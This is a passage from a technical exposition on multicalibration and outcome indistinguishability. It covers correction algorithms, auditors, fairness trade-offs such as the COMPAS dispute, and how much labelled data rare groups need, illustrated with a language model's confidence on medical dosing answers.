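Since each correction can upset other groups, it isn't obvious that the algorithm will ever finish. The proof that it does relies on the Brier score. Take a slice with score $v$ in which the observed frequency is $v+\Delta$. Shifting its scores by $\Delta$ lowers the mean squared error within the slice by

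$$\mathbb{E}[(y-v)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-v-\Delta)^2]=2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[y-v]-\Delta^2=\Delta^2,$$

because the average of $y-v$ in the slice is $\Delta$. If the slice makes up a fraction $w$ of all cases, the Brier score over all the cases falls by $w\Delta^2$. In the example, each correction moves a quarter of the answers by 0.2, so the Brier score falls by $0.25\times0.04=0.01$.

The Brier score is between 0 and 1, so if the algorithm only makes corrections that lower it by at least 0.001, it can make at most 1,000 of them. A correction may worsen calibration in another group, but it still lowers the overall Brier score.

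But rounding scores back to the grid can raise the Brier score slightly. Detommaso and colleagues show that, even with rounding, the algorithm stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, or 400 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Their $\alpha$ limits the product of a group's average squared error and its group share, so the guarantee is looser for small groups.

The bound on the number of corrections doesn't depend on the length of the list, so a list of millions of overlapping groups needs no more corrections in the worst case than a list of four. This may be the most surprising part of the result, and it explains why theorists find multicalibration attractive.

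In practice, developers have to estimate the frequencies from a sample. Each correction changes which answers share a score, so later slices depend on what the sample showed earlier, and a developer who keeps reusing the same data may correct noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one record can affect the result. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration can still require much more data than overall calibration.

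### Finding the worst group

A long list of groups may not require more corrections, but it still has to be searched. If each group is defined by the values of four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups, and checking them one by one before every correction would be slow.

Kim and colleagues replace the search with a second learning algorithm, which they call an auditor. The auditor is trained to predict the first model's errors, $f(x)-y$, from the attributes of each case. If it succeeds, the model is systematically wrong on some kind of case the auditor can identify, and the developer can correct the scores for those cases. Kim and colleagues used ordinary regression methods as auditors. In a test on classifying faces by gender, this improved accuracy for minority groups even though the algorithm never received race as an input, because other features of the images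 were correlated with race.

An auditor may miss an error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that achieving multicalibration on a class of groups is about as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which the learner must find a rule that predicts the labels better than chance whenever some rule in the class does, though the rule it finds may do less well. For many classes, nobody knows an efficient method, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method works in general. An auditor's failure to find an error is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than a check that every group on a list has passed.

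### The effect on accuracy

Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration doesn't make predictions less accurate, apart from a small allowance for approximation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to take any collection of models and build a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true individual probabilities is less than $6\alpha$ worse than that of the best model in the collection. They also show that if the corrections change a model's scores a lot, the new scores must be more accurate.

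Multicalibration doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Giving all 400 answers a score of 0.7 satisfies it when the list has four groups, but the resulting Brier score is 0.21, worse than the achievable 0.17.

Globus-Harris and colleagues worked out when passing does imply the best possible accuracy. For any set of cases where an ideal predictor would do better than a single constant score, some function in the chosen class must also do better than the constant, if only slightly. The four single-attribute groups fail this condition because neither language nor topic alone can improve on a constant 0.7 for the 400 answers, but the two together can. The condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires knowing what the ideal predictor would do.

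### What the guarantee covers

Multicalibration guarantees that, in every listed group, the fraction of correct answers at each score matches that score to within the stated error. The guarantee applies to cases from the same distribution as the data used for the corrections.

The calibration guarantee doesn't cover a group that isn't on the list, even if it is part of a listed group or the overlap of two listed groups. English medical questions, for example, were the overlap of two perfectly calibrated groups. Calibration in every listed group also doesn't make individual scores right, as the different ways of scoring the children's dosing questions showed.

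The guarantee can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the uncorrected model from the example gets another 400 questions, but now only 50 are general questions in English and 50 are medical questions in Spanish, with 150 in each of the other two combinations. Each language and each topic still accounts for 200 questions, so a developer who monitored only those counts would see no change. The model is also as accurate on each combination as before. But its accuracy falls to 60% overall and within each language and each topic, so a score of 0.7 is now 10 points too high for all of them.

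The corrected scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would still hold after this change, because they are right within each combination however many questions it contains. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a general version of this result. The guarantee carries over to a new mix of cases if the class of functions used for multicalibration can closely approximate the ratio of each kind of case's new frequency to its old one.

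No choice of groups protects against a change in the relationship between cases and outcomes. If a software update made the model worse at medical questions in Spanish, the score of 0.9 would be wrong until somebody collected new labels. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that when this relationship differs between settings, generally no single predictor is best for all of them.

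The labels may also be wrong or unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address only the discrimination that arises while a model learns from data. If past discrimination lowered a community's salaries, a perfectly multicalibrated model will accurately predict that its members are less likely to repay, and the bank can keep refusing them loans.

### The conflict with equal error rates

Even accurate scores with good labels can treat groups differently in ways many people find unfair. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

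Both were right about the numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of disagreement is nearly unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

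All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same fraction of each group has the outcome.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $s_1$ the average score of members who have the outcome, and $s_0$ the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

$$(1-b)\,s_0+b\,s_1=b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-b)\,s_0=b\,(1-s_1).$$

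The second and third conditions require $s_0$ and $s_1$ to be the same in both groups. But for any given $s_0$ and $s_1$, at most one value of $b$ between 0 and 1 solves the equation, unless prediction is perfect ($s_0=0$ and $s_1=1$). Groups with different base rates therefore can't share both averages unless prediction is perfect.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A could still complain that her city's sunny days got a forecast of 80% while B's, which were just as sunny, got 20%. Nobody could have known beforehand which days in A would be sunny, so it is hard to see what the forecaster did wrong.

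Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a version for yes-or-no ratings such as "high risk". Let FPR be the false positive rate, the fraction of people without the outcome who get a high-risk rating. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the fraction of people with the outcome who don't get one. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the fraction of people rated high risk who do have the outcome. In a group with base rate $p$, the people wrongly rated high risk make up a fraction $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ of the group, and those rightly rated high risk make up $p\,(1-\text{FNR})$. The ratio of the first fraction to the second must equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, so

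$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. A better score would lower both rates, but they would stay unequal as long as PPV and FNR were the same in both groups and the score still made mistakes.

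Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of the three conditions can hold together only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

Multicalibration extends the conflict to every pair of listed groups with different base rates. For a language model's confidence, the base rate is the fraction of answers that are right. Suppose an app displays only answers with a score of at least 0.7. Before the corrections, it would have displayed all the general answers in both languages, so the error rates would have been equal. After the corrections, it displays every general answer in English, including the 10 wrong ones, and no general answer in Spanish, which hides 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Correcting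 the scores therefore makes the error rates unequal.

A developer could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but answers that were equally likely to be right would then be treated differently. Some people choose this unequal treatment to correct for past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think this approach would make little sense for a test that predicts Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' scores to equalise error rates would only give them worse information.

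The right choice seems to depend on how the prediction is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. A pharmacist deciding whether to double-check a model's dose is in a similar position, and needs to know how often answers with the same score are wrong.

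## Theorems on outcome indistinguishability: predictions that no listed test can refute

Multicalibration checks a model's scores by comparing averages. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed checking them by simulation. Their method keeps every case but replaces its real outcome with a random one, using the model's score as the probability. An answer with a score of 0.8 then counts as right with probability 0.8, whether or not it was actually right. If nobody can tell the simulated records from the real ones, there are no grounds in the data to reject the scores.

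The idea comes from cryptography, where a computed string of digits is random enough if no efficient program can tell it from a truly random one. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, trace the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's.

### A group check rewritten as a test

A test, called a "distinguisher" in the literature, is a program that reads a record and accepts or rejects it. For example, a test could accept a record only if the question is medical, the score is near 0.8 and the answer is wrong.

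The thousand answers at 80% confidence included 100 about drug doses, and 47 of those were wrong. If the other 900 questions weren't medical, the test accepts 47 of the 1,000 real records. In the simulated records, each dosing answer is wrong with probability 0.2, so the test accepts 20 on average. The test's advantage is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.047 and 0.020. Dividing that advantage by the group's share of the records gives the model's calibration error in that group.

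| Accepts wrong answers scored near 0.8 to | Real records accepted | Simulated records accepted, on average | Advantage | Group share | Advantage divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 47 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Questions about children's doses | 15 | 4 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The first row is the overall calibration check, which the model passes. The model's error is twice as large for children's doses as for medical questions generally, but the children's test has less than half the advantage of the general medical test because few records concern children.

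Accepting a record doesn't mean approving of it. All that matters is whether a test accepts real and simulated records equally often.

### The definition

As before, $x$ is a case, $y$ its real outcome and $f(x)$ the model's score. Let $\tilde{y}$ be the simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability $f(x)$ and otherwise 0. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the list of tests and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability if

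$$\left|\,\Pr[A \text{ accepts } (x,y)]-\Pr[A \text{ accepts } (x,\tilde{y})]\,\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal{A}.$$

In words, no test on the list has an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the medical test refutes the model above and the children's test doesn't.

This is possible even though the children's results would occur less than once in 5 million tries if the scores were correct, because $\varepsilon$ limits the advantage of a test that sees a single random record and is not a significance level. An auditor usually has many records. Dwork and colleagues show that, when tests can query the model, limiting single-record tests to an advantage of $\varepsilon/m$ is enough to limit tests of the same size that read $m$ records at once to an advantage of $\varepsilon$. For an auditor with 1,000 records and a limit of 0.05, the single-record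 limit would be 0.00005.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, and has to tell which. What it can find depends on how much access it has to the program:

1. With no access, it sees only the files and outcomes.
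2. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
3. With oracle access, it can also ask for predictions about any other patient, such as one with the same tumour who is ten years older.
4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

The third level is stronger than the second only if the board can choose its questions after seeing a file. If it must ask them all beforehand and can keep only a ten-bit summary of the answers, there are 1,024 possible summaries. Each test the board might run can then be replaced by 1,024 second-level tests, one for each summary.

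### Deriving multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The calculation in the table works for any group. Take a test that accepts a case if it belongs to group $S$ and its outcome is 1. Since the average of $\tilde{y}$ for a given case is $f(x)$, the test's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[x\in S,\,y=1]-\Pr[x\in S,\,\tilde{y}=1]\right|=\Pr[x\in S]\cdot\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-f(x)\mid x\in S\,]\,\right|.$$

The last factor is the error that multiaccuracy limits, so a model is multiaccurate with error $\alpha$ if none of these tests has an advantage greater than $\alpha$ times the smallest group share.

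The argument also works in reverse. A test with no access to predictions defines two groups, the cases it accepts when the outcome is 1 and those it accepts when the outcome is 0. Its advantage can't exceed the sum of the multiaccuracy errors in the two groups, so a predictor passes if each error is below $\varepsilon/2$.

At the second level, a test can also require a particular score $v$. Its advantage is then

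$$\Pr[x\in S,\,f(x)=v]\cdot\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\in S,\,f(x)=v\,]-v\,\right|,$$

which is the slice's share of all cases multiplied by its calibration error. Passing these tests for every group and score therefore gives multicalibration. In the other direction, one can divide each second-level test into groups by outcome and score, and multicalibration with error $\varepsilon/4$ on those groups is enough to pass it.

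The two properties are equivalent in this sense, but their error terms are very different. Suppose there are ten possible scores, the smallest group share is 0.1, and a developer wants calibration errors of at most 0.05. The theorem requires an advantage of at most $0.05^2\times0.1/10$, or 0.000025. An $\varepsilon$ that looks small may therefore guarantee very little about calibration.

### What stronger access costs

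Dwork and colleagues build a model that passes, with a method much like the multicalibration algorithm's. Each correction targets a test whose advantage is too large and lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. Every score starts at 0.5, so that distance is at most 1/4 at first, and there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 133 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

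This limit is the same at every level of access, but the size of the finished model varies. In the table, size means the number of elementary logical operations, $s$ is the size of the largest test, $q$ is the number of queries a test can make, and $d$ is the number of bits that describe a case. $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ means at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| Access | Size of a model that passes |
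|---|---|
| None, or sample | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code, with tests that may grow as a fixed power of the code's length | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

None of these bounds depends on how complicated the real process is, but the last two grow extremely fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Every correction builds copies of a test into the model, and each copy of a test that queries the model ten times contains ten copies of the current model. One correction can then make the model about 21 times larger, and ten corrections can make it more than ten trillion times larger.

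Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that no method could avoid this growth. In their example, the outcome to be predicted depends on the number of cliques of a given size in a network, where a clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. The known ways of counting cliques become very slow as the cliques get larger.

But the counts for different sizes are related. The number of five-point cliques is the number of four-point cliques among each point's neighbours, summed over all points and divided by five. A fast test can therefore check an outcome for size five by querying the model about size four, without doing the slow count. Other tests check size four against size three, and so on down. To pass them all, the model has to be able to do the slow count. If counting cliques is as hard as most researchers believe, the model's running time can't be bounded by any fixed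 power of the tests' running time and $1/\varepsilon$.

"Outcome Indistinguishability" concludes that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the software. The journalists who investigated COMPAS had past defendants' scores and outcomes, which is the second level of access. The theorem is a good argument for giving auditors more access, because it shows that queries can expose errors that equally fast tests without queries would miss. It doesn't show that queries would expose errors in COMPAS, since the proof uses a prediction problem designed to be hard.

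### Wrong about every patient and still not refuted

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are certain to survive five years and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient program can tell from the files which half a patient is in. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 passes every efficient test, although every score is wrong by 0.5.

Dwork and colleagues see both good and bad news in results like this. Passing the tests gives an individual score some meaning, because even a sceptic with all the files couldn't refute it. But a developer can also end up with an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". They cite Dawid's paper on individual risk as an inspiration, and add to his approach a limit on how much computation the checking can use.

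A test with access to the true probabilities could easily refute the clinic's model. It would take a patient's outcome and a probability, and reject with a chance equal to the difference between them. It would never reject the true probabilities, which are all 0 or 1, but would reject the model's 0.5 half the time. Nobody can run this test, because outcomes don't reveal the true probabilities, or even whether they are all 0 or 1.

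A list of every possible test on outcomes would be just as powerful. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that with such a list, the largest advantage equals the average difference between the scores and the true probabilities. For the clinic, the best test would accept a record if the outcome matched the half that the patient was in, but writing that test would require already knowing which patients were going to die.

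Unlimited computing power can't make up for information missing from the files. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely but can't determine whether a person will repay a loan. If the clinic started recording a new measurement, a model that had passed every earlier test might fail tests that use it. The developer could then add those tests and continue correcting the existing scores. Only a limited number of new measurements could expose a substantial error, because each one that did would lead to corrections that brought the scores closer to the true probabilities.

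*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that for any yes-or-no outcome, however complicated, some model can pass tests far larger than itself. This was already implicit in the theorem on code access. In an example from *Supersimulators* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, no test of size up to $s^{100}$ has an advantage above 0.1 against a model of size $s$. The example has no practical use, because $s$ may be as large as the input length raised to a power with 301 digits, but it does show that a test much larger than a model will not always find the model's errors.

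### Who writes the list of tests

Using tests instead of groups still requires choosing a list. Suppose a developer lowers a model's scores for dosing answers to 0.53. The model then passes a test for wrong medical answers at that score, but its scores for children's doses are still 28 points too high, and only a more specific test would reveal that error.

Hu and colleagues consider it useful to be able to choose the tests, and give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions. If its software is wrong 1% of the time, the errors could all involve parked vehicles rather than leaves. A developer without enough data to eliminate every error can at least choose tests for the dangerous ones. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a model with an average individual error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 to one with 0.1 on both measures.

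They suggest including every test below a certain size, assuming that recognising a large obstruction takes a smaller program than recognising a small branch or a plastic bag. That may work for roads, but it is less convincing for medicine, where recognising a dangerous combination of drugs can take more knowledge than recognising a harmless mistake.

The choice of tests also affects how much data a developer needs. Suppose everyone knows that the outcome never occurs in one half of the cases, and nobody knows anything about the other half. A developer needs no data to pass a list of tests that look only at the first half, but must learn the probabilities in the second half from data to pass an equally long and complex list there.

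Adding tests otherwise requires fairly few extra labelled cases. In the simplest version of Dwork and colleagues' method, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. It also grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many cases. Gopalan and Hu write that data and computing resources dictate which groups to consider. Those resources limit the length of the list, but a developer with room for one more test still has to choose whether it covers children's doses or state capitals.

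One way to choose tests is to start from the decisions people will make. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one brings a loss of 0.9, so carrying one makes sense when the chance of rain is at least 10%. A test can check whether the average loss is the same under real and simulated weather, both for people who act on the forecast and for people who follow some simpler rule.

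*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that passing a family of tests like these is equivalent to calibrated multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration. If the simpler rules used only the subject of a question, the miscalibrated law and history model from the previous section would pass these tests. Tests based on average loss may be enough for someone who cares only about the total loss.

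The choice widens when outcomes aren't limited to yes or no. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) extends the comparison of real and simulated outcomes to models that choose among several categories. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that covers numbers, lists of numbers and the next token in a text. It can handle certain infinite collections of tests and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. After $T$ predictions, the largest advantage is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. They state that this doesn't guarantee a model close to the truth.

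One of their examples is rainfall across the 50 US states. Suppose it rains in Massachusetts on half of all days, and in Rhode Island on exactly those days. A model that treats the two states as independent, each with a 50% chance of rain, passes any test that looks at one state at a time. But it predicts rain in both on only 25% of days, instead of the correct 50%. An emergency planner who needs to know whether both states will flood at once would have to add a test for pairs of states to the list.

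The people who choose the tests for a language model also have to decide what counts as a real outcome. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a model as indistinguishable from its training text if no test of limited size can tell the model's next $k$ tokens from the text's own continuation. A model that repeats a common dosing mistake as often as the training text does would pass these tests. To catch the mistake, someone who knows the correct dose has to label the answers.

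## Why the guarantees weaken for rare groups

A developer who adds children's doses to the list of groups may gain very little, because the usual definition of approximate multicalibration tolerates larger errors in smaller groups. Detommaso and colleagues define it through a group's squared calibration error, $K(S)$. To compute this, take the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level within group $S$, square it, and average over the group's answers. The model is multicalibrated with error $\alpha$ if

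$$K(S)<\frac{\alpha}{\Pr[x\in S]}\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C},$$

where $\Pr[x\in S]$ is the group share. With $\alpha=0.01$, the limits are as follows.

| Group share | Limit on squared calibration error | Typical error at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 50% | 0.02 | 14 points |
| 10% | 0.1 | 32 points |
| 2% | 0.5 | 71 points |
| 1% | 1 | 100 points |

Confidence and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, so a squared error can't exceed 1. The definition therefore permits any error for a group with a share of 1% or less.

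The model with a thousand answers at 80% confidence meets this definition. Its dosing answers make up 10% of the total and are overconfident by 27 points, so their squared error is 0.073, under the limit of 0.1. Its answers about children's doses make up 2% and are overconfident by 55 points, so their squared error is 0.30, under the limit of 0.5. Even with both groups on the list, the correction algorithm would stop immediately and leave every score at 80%.

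The definition comes from the Brier score. Correcting a group lowers the overall score by the group's share times its squared error. For the dosing answers, that reduction is only 0.007. The algorithm ignores any group whose correction would lower the score by less than $\alpha$. This rule is sensible for improving the average prediction, but it gives a large error in a small group the same weight as a small error in a large one.

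A smaller $\alpha$ would help, but limiting the typical error to 5 points for a group with a 1% share requires an $\alpha$ of 0.000025. The proven limit on the number of correction rounds, $4/\alpha^2$, would then rise from 40,000 to 6.4 billion. The algorithm also rounds scores to a grid with $1/\alpha$ steps, so the grid would have 40,000 steps, most of them with no answers from a rare group.

Other definitions have similar gaps. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* multiplies each group's expected calibration error by its share, so with a permitted error of 0.05, any group with a share below 5% passes whatever its scores. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a measure of this kind can be small for a rare combination of group and score even when the calibration error there is large. In *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2026),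 Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues defend the weakness as deliberate, arguing that the guarantee should degrade for improbable groups because they supply few samples.

The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sets the same limit for every group. But meeting that limit takes more data as the smallest group shrinks, so rare groups get the same guarantee only when there is enough data.

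### How many labelled cases a rare group needs

The standard formula for estimating a frequency $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.8\times0.2}{0.05^2}\approx246$$

for an accuracy near 80% and a margin of 5 points. If all answers have the same confidence score, 246 random queries are enough to check overall calibration. If a group's share is 0.1%, it takes about 246,000 random queries to find 246 of its members.

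That number is for one confidence level. If only a tenth of the group's answers have a score of 80%, checking that score takes about 2.46 million queries. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, proved that this dependence on rarity is unavoidable. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest group share of interest, $\psi$ the smallest fraction of a group's answers at one confidence level, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted difference between measured and true calibration error. The number of random cases needed is at least proportional to

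$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma\,\psi}.$$

For a finite collection of candidate models, they also proved that this many cases is enough, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and models. Doubling the number of groups or models therefore adds little to the data required, whereas halving the smallest group's share doubles it. The theorem covers only how accurately a developer can measure the errors, so a developer with enough data could still find that every candidate model is badly calibrated.

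Too little data can produce false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 separate groups with 20 answers each, and the model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence in all of them. By chance alone, about ten groups will have 11 or fewer right answers, so the model will look overconfident on them by at least 25 points. An auditor who reports the worst group will nearly always report one of these.

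Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, address this by dividing each group's error by the noise expected in a group of that size, then taking the largest result over all groups as their measure. They found that without this adjustment, the measure was mostly noise. The adjustment weights a group's error roughly by the square root of the group's size, which gives small groups more weight than weighting by size would. In the thousand-answer example, it gives nearly equal results for all dosing answers (about 0.085) and children's doses (about 0.078).

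This is a good way to find the group with the clearest evidence of miscalibration, but that may not be the group with the worst miscalibration, as the children's doses show. A parent would care more about how bad the miscalibration is.

### Oversampling and the cost of expert labels

The obvious remedy is to oversample the rare group instead of sampling at random. If a simple rule can recognise dosing questions, a developer can pick 246 of them out of the query log and have a pharmacist mark only those answers, leaving the other 245,754 unlabelled. Oversampling also tightens the multicalibration limit. With $\alpha=0.01$, raising a group's share of the correction data from 1% to 20% lowers the limit on its squared error from 1 to 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 22 points.

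Oversampling a rare group changes the mix of cases, so the developer has to weight the cases back to their real shares before reporting overall calibration. Accuracy within the group needs no reweighting if the sample is random within that group. A keyword filter that finds only questions containing "dose" would break that condition, because it would miss parents who ask how much syrup to give.

A small service may not have enough queries to sample from. At 1,000 queries a day, it would need about eight months to collect 246 from a group that makes up 0.1% of them. The developer could write extra questions instead, but that would measure the model's accuracy on developers' questions, which may differ from the ones worried parents ask.

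Labelling is a further expense, and Okoroafor (2026) notes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that labels are often the scarce resource. Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes to check an answer. Labelling 246 answers would take about 20 hours, which most developers could afford. Labelling 246 answers at each of ten confidence levels in each of 50 groups would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The total would be lower if the groups overlapped, because one label could count towards several of them.

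So oversampling makes the cost depend on how many groups the developer wants to check and no longer on how rare they are.

### How the data needed grows with precision

The calculation so far is for measuring the error in a known group. Producing a model that is multicalibrated on a whole list of groups is a different task, and researchers didn't work out how much data it takes until 2026.

In April, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that the number of cases needed for multicalibration grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for overall calibration. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted value of ECE times group share. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The result applies when the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and it ignores logarithmic factors.

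Overall calibration needs less data because a model can give every answer the same score, equal to its average accuracy, so the developer has to estimate only one number. The proof uses a problem in which the groups rule out this shortcut. The problem has $m$ kinds of case, where $m$ is slightly smaller than $1/\varepsilon$. Accuracy rises from each kind to the next in roughly even steps, but each kind's accuracy is shifted slightly up or down from the even pattern, by an amount proportional to $1/m$. A model can be multicalibrated on the chosen groups only if its scores match these accuracies closely enough to show which are shifted up and which down. Detecting a shift of about $1/m$ takes about $m^2$ cases of one kind, so detecting the shifts for all $m$ kinds takes about $m^3$ cases.

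The number of groups in this construction grows only as a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the problem by keeping the list of groups short.

If the list of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the data needed grows only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The groups divide the cases into a fixed number of combinations, such as "medical, in Spanish, not about a child", and the developer can estimate the accuracy in each one. But ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations and 20 groups more than a million, so the total data needed may still be enormous.

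In November, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) showed in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that the weaker condition combining multiaccuracy with overall calibration needs less data, about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ when the list isn't too long. Predicting several linked properties of an outcome needs more data. For example, a hospital might want to predict a patient's average length of stay, how much the length varies, and how lopsided the variation is. In August, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) extended the April result to such models in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, showing that the data needed for $k \ge 2$ linked properties grows as $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$.

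| Goal | Growth in data | Extra data to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
| Multiaccuracy with overall calibration | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 316 times |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Multicalibration of three linked properties | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 times |

The second row assumes that the model may choose its scores partly at random, so the same question could get different scores on different days. Requiring fixed scores raises the growth rate to at least $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$, or 464 times the data for a tenth of the error. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proved that the same requirement does not raise the rate for full multicalibration. Fixed scores matter in a hospital, where two patients with identical records would expect identical scores.

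These rates look much worse for a rare group, because $\varepsilon$ includes the group share. An average error of 5 points in a group with a 0.1% share corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00005. At that value, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is 8 trillion. The theorem describes the worst case and leaves out constants, so this isn't a forecast for any real list. Still, it suggests that a developer worried about one known group should sample that group directly rather than rely on a general guarantee.

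Very large classes of groups are also difficult because the methods with the best rates check every group in turn. Okoroafor proved that searching the class with a learning algorithm instead can take more data, because the complexity of the class then multiplies $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rather than $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For some classes, under a standard assumption about computation, it is also easier to train a new multicalibrated model than to calculate how far an existing model is from multicalibration. This is a problem for regulators, who usually have to check models that someone else trained.

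### Partial pooling

When more labels aren't available, a statistician can borrow information from a broader class. Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics would force a choice between the 25% accuracy on children's doses and the 53% on all dosing questions. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{group frequency}+(1-w)\times\text{broader frequency}.$$

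The weight $w$ rises with the number of cases in the group, $n$. One simple choice is $w=n/(n+20)$. With 20 children's questions, $w$ is one half and the estimate is 39%. With 200 questions and the same frequencies, $w$ would be 0.91 and the estimate 27.5%.

Pooling reduces variance, meaning the amount by which the estimate changes from one sample to the next, but it adds bias because the broader class is different. Let $v$ be the variance of the group's own frequency and $d$ the true gap between the group and the broader class. If the broader frequency is known exactly, the expected squared error of the estimate is

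$$w^2v+(1-w)^2d^2,$$

which is smallest when $w=d^2/(d^2+v)$. A small sample makes $v$ large and calls for more pooling. A large gap calls for less.

Suppose the model's true accuracy on children's doses is 45%. The frequency in a sample of 20 would typically be off by 11 points, and the half-pooled estimate by 7. But if the true accuracy is 30%, the sample frequency would typically be off by 10 points and the half-pooled estimate by 13. Pooling then makes the estimate worse by pulling it up towards the 53%, which makes the model overconfident about children's doses.

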